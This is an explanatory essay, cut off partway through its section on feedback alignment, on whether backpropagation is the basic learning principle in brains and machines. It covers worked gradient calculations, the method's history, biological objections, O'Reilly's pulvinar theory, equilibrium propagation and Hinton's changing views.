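# Backpropagation and the question of a single algorithm for intelligence

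## What backpropagation does and what "simplest" can mean

Backpropagation works out how to change each connection in an artificial neural network so that the network makes smaller errors. It is used to train almost all of today's AI. *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization* (Montanari, Bullo and colleagues, 2026) lists the systems that depend on it, including older layered networks and the transformers and diffusion models that now produce text and images. Some researchers take this wide use as a sign that backpropagation is the basic principle of learning, in brains as well as in machines. Others hold that it arises from some simpler rule, or that it is one workable technique among several. Much of the argument depends on which procedure is "simplest", and people use that word to mean quite different things.

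### Neurons, weights and the loss

An artificial neuron takes in numbers from other neurons, multiplies each by the weight, or strength, of the connection it came through, and adds up the results. It usually applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to the sum before passing it on. A weight stands in for the strength of a synapse, the junction where one nerve cell signals to another. In a forward pass, numbers enter at an input layer of neurons, pass through one or more hidden layers, and leave at an output layer.

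A network learns by changing its weights, guided by the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network is doing. Sanderson and Pullen (2017), in *What is backpropagation really doing?*, use the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. Its loss on one image is the sum, over all the output neurons, of the squared difference between the output it gave and the output it should have given. This network has 13,002 adjustable numbers. Most are weights, and the rest are biases, constants that shift a neuron's sum up or down. The gradient lists how much the loss would change for a small change in each of these numbers. If the entry for one weight is 3.2 and the entry for another is 0.1, a small change to the first weight moves the loss 32 times as far as the same change to the second.

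Credit assignment is the problem of working out which connections are responsible for an outcome. Whittington and Bogacz (2019), in *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, describe a child learning to name letters. When the child says the wrong sound, the fault may lie in connections in the visual, speech, or associative areas of the brain, or in all of them. The error of an output neuron is easy to calculate as the difference between its output and the right answer, which a parent supplies, but neurons in the middle are given no right answer to compare with.

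### A chain of two weights

The smallest network with this problem has one input, one hidden neuron and one output neuron, joined in a row by two weights. Sanderson and Pullen (2017), in *Backpropagation calculus*, build their derivation on a network of this kind, with a single neuron in each layer. Leave out the biases and the activation function, and the forward pass is two multiplications. Write x for the input, h for the hidden neuron's value, y for the output, t for the target and L for the loss:

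h = w1 × x

y = w2 × h

L = ½ × (y − t)²

The chain rule of calculus covers cases where one quantity affects another through a series of steps: the overall rate of change is the product of the rates at each step. The loss changes with the output at the rate y − t. The output changes with w2 at the rate h, and with the hidden value at the rate w2. The hidden value changes with w1 at the rate x. Multiplying along the chain gives both gradients:

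gradient for w2 = (y − t) × h

gradient for w1 = (y − t) × w2 × x

Suppose the input is 1, w1 is 0.5, w2 is 2 and the target is 2. The hidden neuron's value is 0.5 and the output is 1, so the error at the output is 1 − 2 = −1 and the loss is 0.5. The gradient for w2 is the error times the hidden neuron's value, −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. Carrying the error back across the connection between the hidden neuron and the output multiplies it by w2, giving −1 × 2 = −2. The gradient for w1 is that result times the input, −2 × 1 = −2. Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and raising w1 lowers it four times as fast.

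We can confirm this directly by raising w1 from 0.5 to 0.51 and leaving everything else alone. The loss drops from 0.5 to 0.4802, a rate of −1.98, and the rate gets closer to −2 as the change in w1 gets smaller.

The network learns by moving each weight against its gradient. The size of the move is the gradient times a fraction called the learning rate. At a rate of 0.1, w1 goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and w2 from 2 to 2.05. The output rises to 1.435 and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.16. A second round lowers the loss to about 0.04. At a rate of 1, both weights would instead jump to 2.5, the output to 6.25 and the loss to about 9, because a gradient is only a reliable guide near the current weights.

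The formula for w1's gradient contains w2, and most of the later dispute about brains goes back to that. If w2 had been −2, the input would still be 1 and the hidden neuron would still carry 0.5, so w1 and the neurons at its two ends would be the same during the forward pass. But the gradient for w1 would be +6, so reducing the error would mean lowering w1 rather than raising it. Whatever adjusts w1 therefore needs information about w2, a connection further along.

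Bigger networks add some bookkeeping and no new idea. The activation function contributes one more factor to the product, its slope at the neuron's current sum. And a neuron usually feeds many others, so a change in it reaches the loss along many paths, whose effects add up. Two lines then cover any layered network:

error of a neuron = slope × sum over the neurons it feeds of (connecting weight × that neuron's error)

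gradient for a weight = activity of the sending neuron × error of the receiving neuron

Backpropagation starts with the errors at the output and applies the first line to each earlier layer in turn, working back to the input. In a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons and ten outputs, a single weight into the first hidden layer affects the loss along 10¹⁹ separate paths. Adding up errors one layer at a time accounts for all these paths without listing them.

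In Hebbian plasticity, a connection strengthens when the neurons at both ends are active together. Sanderson and Pullen see a loose likeness to this in backpropagation, because it makes the largest changes to connections from the most active neurons. The likeness holds only for the sending neuron. For the receiving neuron, backpropagation uses an error where Hebbian plasticity uses activity, and computing that error is the hard part.

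### Gradient descent is a separate step

Backpropagation computes the gradient. Gradient descent then uses it to change the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which is how w1 moved to 0.7 and w2 to 2.05. In practice, a program averages the gradient over a small random batch of examples, perhaps 100, before each change. This is called stochastic gradient descent. People often use "backpropagation" to mean the whole process, but gradient descent can also use a gradient computed another way, such as by the nudge test, which found nearly the same gradient without a backward pass.

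In the discussion under *Brains and backprop a key timeline crux*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that the important question is whether the brain uses gradient descent, however it gets the gradient, and that many of the usual objections apply only to the textbook procedure. The commenter compared this to a supply chain of competing companies, where prices behave much like gradients even though no central program runs backward through the economy to compute them. The post's author agreed that gradient descent was the crux but asked how a brain might do it efficiently without backpropagation. The reply was that finding a derivative always amounts to solving a system of linear equations in which most of the coefficients are zero. Backpropagation solves the system by starting at the end and working back, and mathematicians have plenty of other solvers. The reply gives a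 good reason to think alternatives exist, but it includes no example that neurons could run.

### What the backward pass costs

The main argument for backpropagation in machines is that it saves computation. The obvious alternative is to repeat the nudge test for every weight. For a network with a million weights, a single training example would then take a million forward passes, each with a different weight changed, plus one with nothing changed. Backpropagation gets the same million numbers from one forward pass and one backward pass.

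The backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a guide that came out of work at Google DeepMind, explains why. Going forward, each layer performs one large multiplication, activities times weights. Going backward, it performs two of the same size, one to produce the gradient for its own weights and one to produce the errors for the layer before. Each token (a word or piece of a word) therefore takes two operations per weight going forward and four going backward, or about six billion operations in a model with a billion weights. Testing those weights one at a time would take a billion forward passes of two billion operations each, over 300 million times as much arithmetic.

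The two-to-one ratio is a rule of thumb. Epoch AI's *backward forward FLOP ratio* (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) puts it at one to one for the first layer, which has no earlier layer to send errors to. With small batches it can reach three to one, because the work of updating the weights is no longer negligible. None of these ratios grows with the number of weights, which makes very large networks practical to train.

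Backpropagation instead needs extra memory. The gradient for w2 depended on h, the hidden neuron's value from the forward pass, so the computer has to store every such value until the backward pass uses it. How To Scale Your Model calculates that a language model with 64 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, would need about 84 terabytes to store these values for a batch of four million tokens. Engineers avoid most of this storage by saving only some of the values and recomputing the others during the backward pass, which takes extra arithmetic.

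### Where the method came from

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous with a 1986 paper in *Nature*. One of their networks learned to complete statements about family trees, and the numbers it came to use for each person encoded nationality and generation, which nobody had programmed in. Others had found the procedure earlier. *Backstory of backpropagation*, a historical essay, argues that it needed only a slight generalization of a method that control theorists knew well in the 1950s, and the textbook chapter *Backpropagation* credits Bryson in 1961 and Dreyfus in 1962 with key steps in that field. Seppo Linnainmaa set out the general calculation in a Finnish master's thesis in 1970, to study how rounding errors build up in long computations. Paul Werbos worked it out in 1971, put it in a Harvard thesis in 1974 and struggled until about 1982 to publish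 it. Rumelhart, unaware of the others, reinvented it that same year. The neural network pioneers of the 1960s had missed it, probably in part because they modeled neurons as all-or-none switches. A small change in a switch's input almost always leaves its output unchanged, so there is no useful slope for the chain rule to use. Bernard Widrow, who built one of the first trainable machines of this kind, recalled that his group "would have given our eye teeth" for such a method.

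### The biological objections

Neuroscientists were skeptical almost at once. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, granted in *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989) that the new algorithms had remarkable properties and had seemed to promise a fresh approach to the brain. But he judged most of the networks "unrealistic in important respects". Four complaints have recurred since, and each applies to a particular step in the two-weight calculation.

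The best-known objection is weight transport. The calculation multiplied the error by w2 to carry it from the output back to the hidden neuron. A synapse passes signals only one way, so the brain would need separate backward connections whose strengths match the forward ones, and there is no known way for one synapse to detect the strength of another. Stephen Grossberg raised the problem in 1987. Whittington and Bogacz note that neurons in the cortex connect in both directions far more often than chance would produce, but not always, and that even where they do, the two strengths would still have to be made to match. The objection is weaker than it once looked, since networks can learn a fair amount with fixed random backward connections, a scheme called feedback alignment.

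Backpropagation also has separate phases, a forward run in which the weights stay fixed and then a backward run. Some models that aim to be more brainlike keep a version of this, in which each synapse changes in one direction before the right answer arrives and in the opposite direction afterward. These models need a signal to every synapse that marks the current phase, and Whittington and Bogacz say it is unclear whether the brain has one. They suggest that rhythms such as the theta oscillation of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, might provide it.

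A third complaint is that backpropagation needs stored activity. The value h = 0.5 had to stay available until the error came back. A computer can keep it in memory, but a living neuron keeps receiving new input, so its activity may reflect something else by the time an error arrives. Montanari and colleagues describe the common view that biological learning comes from local, continuous interaction among neurons, with no pause between using the network and correcting it.

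Finally, an error can be negative, like the −1 in the example, but a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate. Montanari and colleagues also point to Dale's law, the finding that a cortical neuron either excites or inhibits the cells it feeds, but not both. A brain that sent errors backward would have to encode "too high" and "too low" indirectly, perhaps as a rise or fall from a resting rate or in separate groups of cells. Real neurons also communicate in spikes, which are brief pulses of fixed size, and it is not obvious how to get the slope in the error formula from a spike.

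These problems interact, so fixing one can bring back another. One complaint in the LessWrong post is that a single neuron cannot represent both a feature of the world and the error in that feature. A reader asked why some neurons could not represent features and others errors. The reply was that they could, but then there would be two networks, and one would have to explain how the weights of the error network come to match those of the feature network.

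Together, the four complaints make it very hard to believe that a brain follows the textbook procedure exactly, but they are much weaker evidence against a brain that arrives at roughly the same weight changes in another way. Whittington and Bogacz review several models that do this on small tasks such as reading digits, with changes at each synapse that depend only on the two neurons it connects.

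### Four senses of "simple"

A learning rule can be simple in the sense that it is short to write down. Backpropagation takes only two lines and the chain rule. Random trial and error is even shorter and needs no calculus. It changes the weights at random, measures the loss, and keeps the change if the loss fell.

A rule can also be simple in the sense that it needs little computation, and by that measure backpropagation is simpler than trial and error. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with about as much computation as three forward passes, whatever the size of the network. Trial and error gets a single number from each forward pass, and in a large network noise hides most of the guidance in that number.

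Neuroscientists usually use "simple" in another sense, to mean that a rule is local and uses only signals physically available at the connection being changed. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of how neural networks compute and learn, distinguishes rules that use information present at the synapse from rules that need information about other weights or activities. Backpropagation needs such information, as we saw in the gradient for w1.

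The Boltzmann machine shows what locality can cost. Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski developed this network of randomly switching neurons in the early 1980s. Each weight changes according to how often the two neurons it joins are active together, once with data present and once with the network running freely, and the change is the difference between the two measurements. No errors travel anywhere. According to *Backstory of backpropagation*, Hinton thought at the time that this must be how the brain works, and still regards it as the nicest piece of theory he will ever do. Then came the simulations. Both measurements are noisy, their difference is noisier still, and learning crawled. Sejnowski tried backpropagation and found it about ten times as fast, and more accurate if left to run. He went on thinking it the less elegant of the two. (The Boltzmann machine is also not free of the phase problem,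 since something has to switch the data on and off.)

The last sense of "simple" is needing little structure in advance, and backpropagation does badly by that standard. It requires neurons with usable slopes, connections without loops (or a way to unroll the loops in time), a loss with a known slope at the output, a backward route that matches the forward one, storage for activity and a schedule for the two passes. The starting weights also have to differ, because hidden neurons that start out identical receive identical errors and stay identical. That was Hinton's first objection when Rumelhart explained the method to him in 1982, and the standard answer is to start with random weights. All of this is easy to overlook because a few lines of software supply it on a computer, but evolution and development would have to build it in an animal. Trial and error needs only a score and a way to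 undo a bad change. Hebbian plasticity doesn't even need the score, but without one nothing guarantees that it improves performance at anything.

So an engineer can call backpropagation simple and a neuroscientist can call it complicated without the two disagreeing about any fact.

### Three questions

Debates about backpropagation tend to run three questions together, and people use evidence on one to answer another.

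On present evidence, backpropagation and its close relatives train machines best. Al Mubasher and Awad find that network designs have multiplied while training methods have not, and that the largest systems still learn from gradients of this kind. They attribute this partly to hardware. Mainstream AI chips are very good at the large, regular blocks of arithmetic that backpropagation needs and poor at the scattered, irregular updates that many local rules need, so a rule that does worse than backpropagation on these chips might do better on others.

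*Brains and backprop a key timeline crux* distinguishes what the brain actually does from what evolution could plausibly have produced, and both from what is possible for living cells at all. For example, humans walk on legs. Wings or fins would have been plausible, since other animals have them. Wheels might be possible for living tissue, but it is hard to see how evolution would produce them. Most of the biological objections to backpropagation, and most of the models that answer them, concern what is plausible or possible. Only experiments can settle what brains actually do, so a model in which neurons approximate backpropagation doesn't show that any real neurons do.

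Knowing which learning rule the brain uses would not settle whether intelligence comes from one mechanism, because a learning rule also needs an arrangement of neurons, a loss, and a stream of experience to work on. One reader of the LessWrong post argues that even if children ran backpropagation on every sentence they heard, that would explain little about how their knowledge of grammar works, since backpropagation can train so many different things. The post's author leans the other way and thinks that if evolution and human engineers both arrived at backpropagation as the way to tune large networks, that would suggest deep learning is on the right track and human-level AI is closer than it would otherwise seem. The reader and the author could agree about how synapses change and still disagree about how much of intelligence that explains.

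## The view that backpropagation is the principle, in brains as in machines

In *This is how the Neocortex Learns* (2026), Randall O'Reilly, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, argues that evolution and engineers arrived at the same method. The neocortex is the outer sheet of the mammalian brain and is especially large in humans. In O'Reilly's view, a theory of how it learns has to name a procedure powerful enough to produce human intelligence, show that known circuits could carry it out, and explain the chemistry at the synapse. His argument rests mainly on the first requirement, which he thinks only backpropagation meets. He calls this "essentially an open-and-shut case". Decades of attempts to simplify or replace backpropagation have failed to displace it, he argues, so the cortex must be doing something close to it, and neuroscientists have to find out how.

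Machines have achieved more since O'Reilly wrote. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's language model. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library have full confidence in the proof, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician's Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026).

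Models of this kind first learn to predict text and then get further training by reinforcement, in which good answers earn a reward. The second stage keeps the same learning rule. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast that programs compute and apply gradients in much the same way in both kinds of training. Backpropagation was not solely responsible for the proof, which also depended on the model's architecture, a great deal of text and computing power, and Alpöge's guidance. But O'Reilly's premise still holds, because it is only that no other learning rule has trained anything comparable from scratch.

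### An error as a change over time

A brain could implement backpropagation with separate neurons that carry errors, as in some versions of predictive coding. O'Reilly counts three populations of neurons in such a scheme: one for ordinary activity, one for the returning signal and one for the difference. He doubts that the cortex could keep them separate, because its layers and neurons are so widely interconnected. In his temporal derivative model, the same neurons carry both activity and error. The error is the change in a neuron's activity between a prediction and the outcome that follows.

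A variant of the two-weight chain shows how this works. The connection between the hidden and output neurons carries activity in both directions with the same strength. The input is 1, w1 is 0.6, w2 is 0.5 and the target is 1.

In the prediction phase, the input excites the hidden neuron, and the hidden and output neurons excite each other. The hidden neuron settles at 0.8 and the output neuron at 0.4, since 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

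In the outcome phase, the actual event drives the output neuron to 1. The extra activity travels back along the connection and raises the hidden neuron to 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.1.

The hidden neuron's activity has risen by 0.3, the product of the output's shortfall (0.6) and the connecting weight (0.5). Backpropagation computes the same product, with the opposite sign, when it carries an error back. The synapse from the input can now change in proportion to the input times 0.3, using only the activity on its two sides.

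If the output had been too high, the hidden neuron's firing rate would have fallen instead, so negative errors do not need negative firing rates. Weight transport is still a problem. The hidden neuron gets the right error only because the downward connection is as strong as the upward one.

The idea of learning from two phases goes back to the Boltzmann machine. Hinton and James McClelland used it again in 1988 in a model called recirculation, and O'Reilly derived a generalized version from the equations of backpropagation in 1996.

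### The pulvinar and the 200-millisecond cycle

The example took the target as given, but a brain needs something to deliver the outcome after the prediction. O'Reilly proposes that the pulvinar does this. The pulvinar is part of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with the cortex. It serves the back of the cortex, including the visual areas, and a neighboring part of the thalamus does the same for the front.

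Pulvinar cells receive two kinds of input. Many connections of ordinary strength come from layer 6 of higher cortical areas and together produce a prediction. A few unusually strong connections, sometimes only one, come from layer 5 cells in lower areas. These layer 5 cells fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise silent.

For roughly the first 100 milliseconds of a cycle, pulvinar activity reflects what the higher areas predict. Then a burst imposes a copy of the lower area's activity on the pulvinar. The primary visual cortex, for instance, supplies the outcomes that train the secondary visual cortex. Throughout the cycle, the pulvinar sends its current activity back to the cortex without subtracting the prediction from the outcome, and the change from one to the other spreads through the cortex's own two-way connections. A full cycle takes about 200 milliseconds,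 so the cortex would get about five training signals a second.

Each synapse also has to detect the change. O'Reilly proposes that it compares a fast running average of recent activity, which mostly reflects the outcome, with a slow one, which still partly reflects the prediction. He assigns the fast average to CaMKII, an enzyme that strengthens the synapse, and the slow one to DAPK1, an enzyme that weakens it. Both respond to the same calcium signal. If CaMKII responds faster, rising activity strengthens the synapse, falling activity weakens it and steady activity leaves it unchanged. Jang and colleagues found this pattern in pairs of neurons in 2026, but the difference in speed between the enzymes is still a hypothesis.

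This would deal with two of the older complaints, because the slow average stores the earlier activity and the synapse does not need a separate signal to indicate the phase. Something must still stop the synapse from learning in reverse when the burst ends and the next prediction takes over.

The anatomy fits the theory well, but it would also fit other theories. *Deep Predictive Learning in Neocortex and Pulvinar* (2020), an earlier version by O'Reilly and colleagues, proposed that outcomes arrive about every 100 milliseconds, so a rhythm at one particular speed is not strong evidence for the mechanism. Researchers at the University of Oxford have proposed a circuit inside the cortex itself, in which neurons in layer 2/3 make the predictions and layer 5 provides the outcomes.

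In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), Lillicrap, Santoro, Hinton and colleagues make a wider proposal that does not depend on the pulvinar or on any rhythm. They accept that feedback connections probably cannot deliver the errors that textbook backpropagation requires. But those connections are everywhere in the cortex, and they alter the activity of the neurons they reach. The resulting differences in activity could serve as errors at each synapse. A difference might be between two moments, as in O'Reilly's account, or between two signals present at once, such as activity from below and a target from above. The wider proposal is harder to refute, because so many circuits would count as examples of it.

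### When activity differences give the exact gradient

The hidden neuron in the example clearly moved the right way. Scellier and Bengio (2016) proved in *Equilibrium Propagation* that, under certain conditions, the same method works in a network with many layers and loops, where this is less obvious.

Their theorem covers networks whose activity settles by running downhill on an energy, a number that the weights assign to every possible pattern of activity. Write E for the energy and C for the loss at the output. In the free phase the network settles with only the input present. In the nudged phase a weak force pulls the output toward the target, and the network settles again on a combined energy

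F = E + β × C

where β is the strength of the nudge. With θ standing for the weights, the theorem is

gradient of the loss = limit, as β → 0, of (1/β) × (∂F/∂θ in the nudged state − ∂F/∂θ in the free state)

The term ∂F/∂θ is the rate at which the combined energy changes with each weight. In a network of simple neurons it is just the product of the activities at the two ends of the connection, with a minus sign. Gradient descent then becomes a local rule:

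change in a weight ∝ (1/β) × (product of the two activities when nudged − product when free)

On the two-way chain, the exact gradient is −0.4 for w1 and −0.8 for w2, so w2 should increase twice as much as w1. With β at 0.01, the output moves from 0.4 to about 0.408 and the hidden neuron from 0.8 to about 0.804. The rule then increases w1 by 0.395 and w2 by 0.793, very close to the exact values. If we instead force the output to 1, as in the outcome phase, and take the plain difference of the products, the increases are 0.3 and 0.78. Both weights still move in the right direction, but w2 now changes 2.6 times as much as w1.

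So the result is exact only for a vanishingly small nudge. The network must also settle fully into a stable state in each phase, and each connection must have the same strength in both directions. Under these conditions, the nudged phase does the same job as a backward pass, without a separate circuit for errors. *Equilibrium Propagation* described the nudged phase as a kind of backpropagation. *Updates of Equilibrium Prop Match Gradients of Backprop Through Time* (2019) reports a later proof that this phase is equivalent to recurrent backpropagation, an older method for networks with loops.

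Brains are unlikely to meet any of the conditions exactly, and researchers have been relaxing them. In *Finite-Nudge Equilibrium Propagation in Thermal Ensembles*, Litman (2025) proves that in a noisy network the two-phase rule follows an exact gradient even when the nudge is large. However, this is the gradient of the loss plus a penalty for how far the nudge shifts the network's activity, rather than of the loss alone.

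The symmetry condition is harder to avoid. Kendall (2026) explains in *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model* that for the method to work, disturbing neuron A must affect neuron B exactly as much as disturbing B affects A. Real neurons generally break this rule, partly because each has a recovery process that opposes its own firing. Kendall shows that in one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron, the voltages still respond symmetrically once the network is steady. Kendall also trained a network with five hidden layers of these neurons to read handwritten digits with a 2.8% error rate. But the connections in that network are symmetric by design, and a network in a steady state is not firing spikes.

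Until recently, nobody had made the method work at large scale. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) trained a ten-layer network on 1.28 million full-size photographs in 1,000 categories. The correct category was missing from the network's top five predictions 13.23% of the time, compared with 12.20% for the same network trained with backpropagation.

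The same experiments raise a difficulty for O'Reilly. Kerjan and colleagues compared nudging the output with clamping it, which means setting its value directly. O'Reilly used weak clamping in 1996, and the strong bursts into the pulvinar look more like clamping than a faint nudge. Even weak clamping does not generally follow the gradient of any loss. In the experiments, clamping did about as well as nudging on a set of small, easy images but clearly worse on a harder set.

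O'Reilly has implemented his own account in Axon, a simulator with spiking neurons, which has learned a range of tasks chosen to resemble human cognition. Those tasks are far smaller in scale than training a large language model. His evidence of scaling therefore comes from exact backpropagation, while his biological evidence is for an approximation that has not yet been shown to scale.

### What Hinton and Sutskever have said

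Hinton has spent much of his career hoping that the brain learns by something like backpropagation. His University of Toronto page describes his aim as finding an efficient learning procedure and showing that it is "how the brain learns to see". He opened a 2007 talk with a story in which his daughter, then 15, answered "Oh, Daddy, not again" when he told his family at dinner that he had finally figured out how the brain works (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

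In a 2016 talk, "Can the brain do backpropagation?", Hinton addressed neuroscientists' objections one by one. One objection was that people mostly learn without a teacher. According to a summary in *Backpropagation everywhere* (2018), he replied that a network can get errors in other ways, for example by trying to reconstruct its own input or by comparing a prediction made from local detail with one made from the wider context. He also argued that spikes do no harm, because the randomness they add works as regularization, which keeps a network from fitting the noise in its training data.

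A year later he told the news site Axios that he was deeply suspicious of backpropagation and that the field might have to throw it away and start again. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, a 2018 paper he wrote with Bartunov, Santoro and others, begins by calling backpropagation "impossible to implement in a real brain". They tested several substitutes that were more brainlike, many of which did well on handwritten digits but fell well behind backpropagation on harder images. The 2020 proposal with Lillicrap is consistent with that claim about the brain, since it replaces the textbook procedure with an approximation.

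Fridman asked Sutskever, who had been Hinton's student, about the suggestion to throw backpropagation away. Sutskever interpreted it more mildly, as saying that if researchers can't find backpropagation in the brain, they should see what they can learn from the brain's own method. He still called himself "a big fan" of backpropagation. It solves the problem of finding a neural circuit that satisfies some constraints, and he thought a very different replacement was unlikely but possible. He was talking about what engineers should use, so his answer doesn't commit him to the claim that the cortex computes gradients.

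Hinton later moved further from that claim. In 2022 he proposed the forward-forward algorithm, a substitute for backpropagation that has no backward pass. In May 2023, just after leaving Google, he told *MIT Technology Review* that backpropagation might be better than whatever the brain does. He reasoned that GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, even though a large language model has at most about a trillion connections and a brain has about 100 trillion.

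If that is right, O'Reilly's conclusion does not follow even though his premise is true, because backpropagation could be the most powerful learning rule anyone has found without being the one the brain uses. Hinton's comparison is quite rough, since it counts facts, which language models are unusually good at storing, and leaves out the connections that a brain uses for sight, movement and other functions.

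### People learn from far less data

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, according to an estimate by the organizers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. Alibaba trained Qwen3, an open model released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or very roughly 27 trillion words, which is about 270,000 times as many. If the brain learns in the same way, it is hard to see why it needs so many fewer words.

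The usual reply is that evolution has already done much of the learning. In the LessWrong discussion of *brains and backprop a key timeline crux*, one commenter suggests that people narrow down what a sentence could mean mostly through inborn grammatical instincts. This must be partly right, but evolution cannot have handed down a trained network. The human genome has about three billion letters, or some 750 megabytes, far too little to list the strengths of 100 trillion synapses. It could specify a wiring plan, some drives and the learning rules themselves. Evolution also works by trial and error, which Hinton, in an interview with the writer Martin Ford, called much slower than backpropagation. The reply also weakens the view that backpropagation is the principle, because it credits much of the learning to a different process.

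Others answer that the comparison should count sensory data rather than words. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with around two megabytes a second arriving through the optic nerves. The total is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. But much of this visual data is repetitive, and children born blind learn to talk at close to the normal age. Rich visual input may explain a lot about how children come to understand the physical world, but it explains much less about how they learn language from so few words.

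Hinton replied in 2023 that an adult learning a new task should be compared with a model that has already been trained, because the adult brings decades of experience. Such models can pick up new tasks from a few examples. This argument works for adults but not for children, who don't have decades of experience.

O'Reilly accepts that the brain has a second, much faster kind of plasticity, best known from the hippocampus, in which a strong signal to one part of a neuron marks its synapses for change for several seconds. He thinks this lets the brain quickly learn to read out what slower, error-driven learning has built in the cortex, which could account for some one-shot learning. So on his account, backpropagation is the principle of slow learning in the cortex, not of all learning in the brain.

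A gap in efficiency is poor evidence about the learning rule, because many other things affect how well a network learns. In one of the comparisons by Kerjan and colleagues, on shrunken photographs, changing the loss cut the top-five error from about 56% to about 36%, while switching between equilibrium propagation and backpropagation changed it by about a tenth of a percentage point. The brain might learn far more from each example through a better loss, a better architecture or better choices about what to attend to, while using much the same learning rule.

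Brains and machines seem to face different learning problems. Hinton has pointed out that a person lives for only about two billion seconds, which leaves around 50,000 connections for every second of experience. A language model has far fewer connections and far more data. A learning rule that is excellent at fitting a huge amount of text into relatively few weights may not be the best one for a brain, which has many synapses and relatively little data.

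### From machines to brains

Even without the problem of data, success in machines would not show that brains work the same way. O'Reilly argues that the brain must use backpropagation because nothing else we know of works, but the brain could be using a method nobody has thought of. He replies that researchers have put enormous effort into finding alternatives, so a more powerful rule looks less and less likely to exist. This is reasonable, but most of that effort went into methods that suit digital computers, and researchers could easily have missed a rule that needs living cells or analog circuits. The brain also needs only a rule that is good enough, given its wiring and a lifetime of experience, even if that rule is no more powerful than backpropagation.

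The record in machines supports the narrower claim that a deep network learns much better when each connection gets specific information about how it affects the outcome. The cortex is deep enough to have the same problem of working out each connection's effect, so it is hard to believe that purely Hebbian learning, which uses no error signal of any kind, accounts for human abilities.

The success of language models does not show whether feedback connections in the cortex carry the error signals of backpropagation or some other signal for changing neurons deep in the network. *Target learning rather than backpropagation explains learning in the mammalian neocortex* (de Haan, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2025) treats backpropagation and target learning as competing theories and favors the second. In target learning, the feedback specifies the activity a neuron should have had instead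 of an error to reduce.

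## The view that gradient learning grows out of a simpler local rule

O'Reilly and Hinton start from backpropagation and look for circuits that could approximate it, whereas a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) starts from a short, local rule for changing synapses. The group argues that almost any network following this rule will end up doing a form of gradient descent, although nothing in the network calculates a derivative. If the group is right, backpropagation is a special case of something more basic. The argument grew out of a 2016 discovery that the backward connections don't have to match the forward ones.

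### Feedback alignment

Feedback alignment changes one step in the two-weight chain, where the input was 1, w1 was 0.5, w2 was 2 and the target was 2. When the error goes back to the hidden neuron, a fixed number, b, which has nothing to do with w2, takes the place of w2:

change in w1 = −η × (y − t) × b × x

change in w2 = −η × (y − t) × h

The learning rate η is 0.1, as before. With b = 1, w1 rises from 0.5 to 0.6, w2 rises to 2.05, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.30. This is slower than backpropagation, which raised w1 to 0.7 and reduced the loss to 0.16 in one step. With b = −1, the hidden neuron gets an error of the wrong sign, w1 drops to 0.4, and the loss rises to about 0.70.

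If the network with b = −1 keeps training, its loss climbs for eight rounds, to about 7.6, and then starts to fall. By that point w1 is negative, which makes the hidden neuron's value negative, so lowering w2 raises the output. The ordinary rule for w2 lowers it past zero in the twelfth round, and by the thirteenth the loss is under 0.05. Both weights are now negative, so w2 has the same sign as the feedback, which stayed at −1 throughout.

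The two rules show why. The first weight moves in proportion to b times the error, and the second moves in proportion to w1 times the same error. For small steps it follows that

b × w2 − ½ × w1² = constant

so whenever w1 grows in size, in either direction, w2 has to move toward the sign of b. Information about b gets into w1, and from there into w2.

This rescue would have failed if the hidden neuron's output, like a firing rate, could not go below zero. The neuron would have stopped firing in the fourth round, and learning would have stopped with the loss at 2. A network with many hidden neurons is less likely to fail this way, because random feedback will almost always suit some of them from the start.

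In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016) discovered the effect in networks of that kind, where a fixed table of random numbers takes the place of b. They showed that the feedback is useful as long as its signal lies, on average, within 90 degrees of the one backpropagation would deliver. At first the angle is about 90 degrees, so the feedback neither helps nor hurts. The angle then shrinks as the forward weights align, though it never reaches zero. To see the mechanism at work, the researchers trained the first layer with the second frozen, then the second with the first frozen, and then the first again. Training the first layer did little good until the last phase.

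On handwritten digits, feedback alignment misclassified 2.1% of test images and backpropagation 2.4%, with settings chosen to suit backpropagation. Removing half the forward and half the backward connections at random raised feedback alignment's error rate only to 2.4%. The same year, Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sent the output error straight to every hidden layer through random connections, with no layer-by-layer backward pass. This did almost as well as backpropagation on digits and small photographs, at least in networks where every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer.

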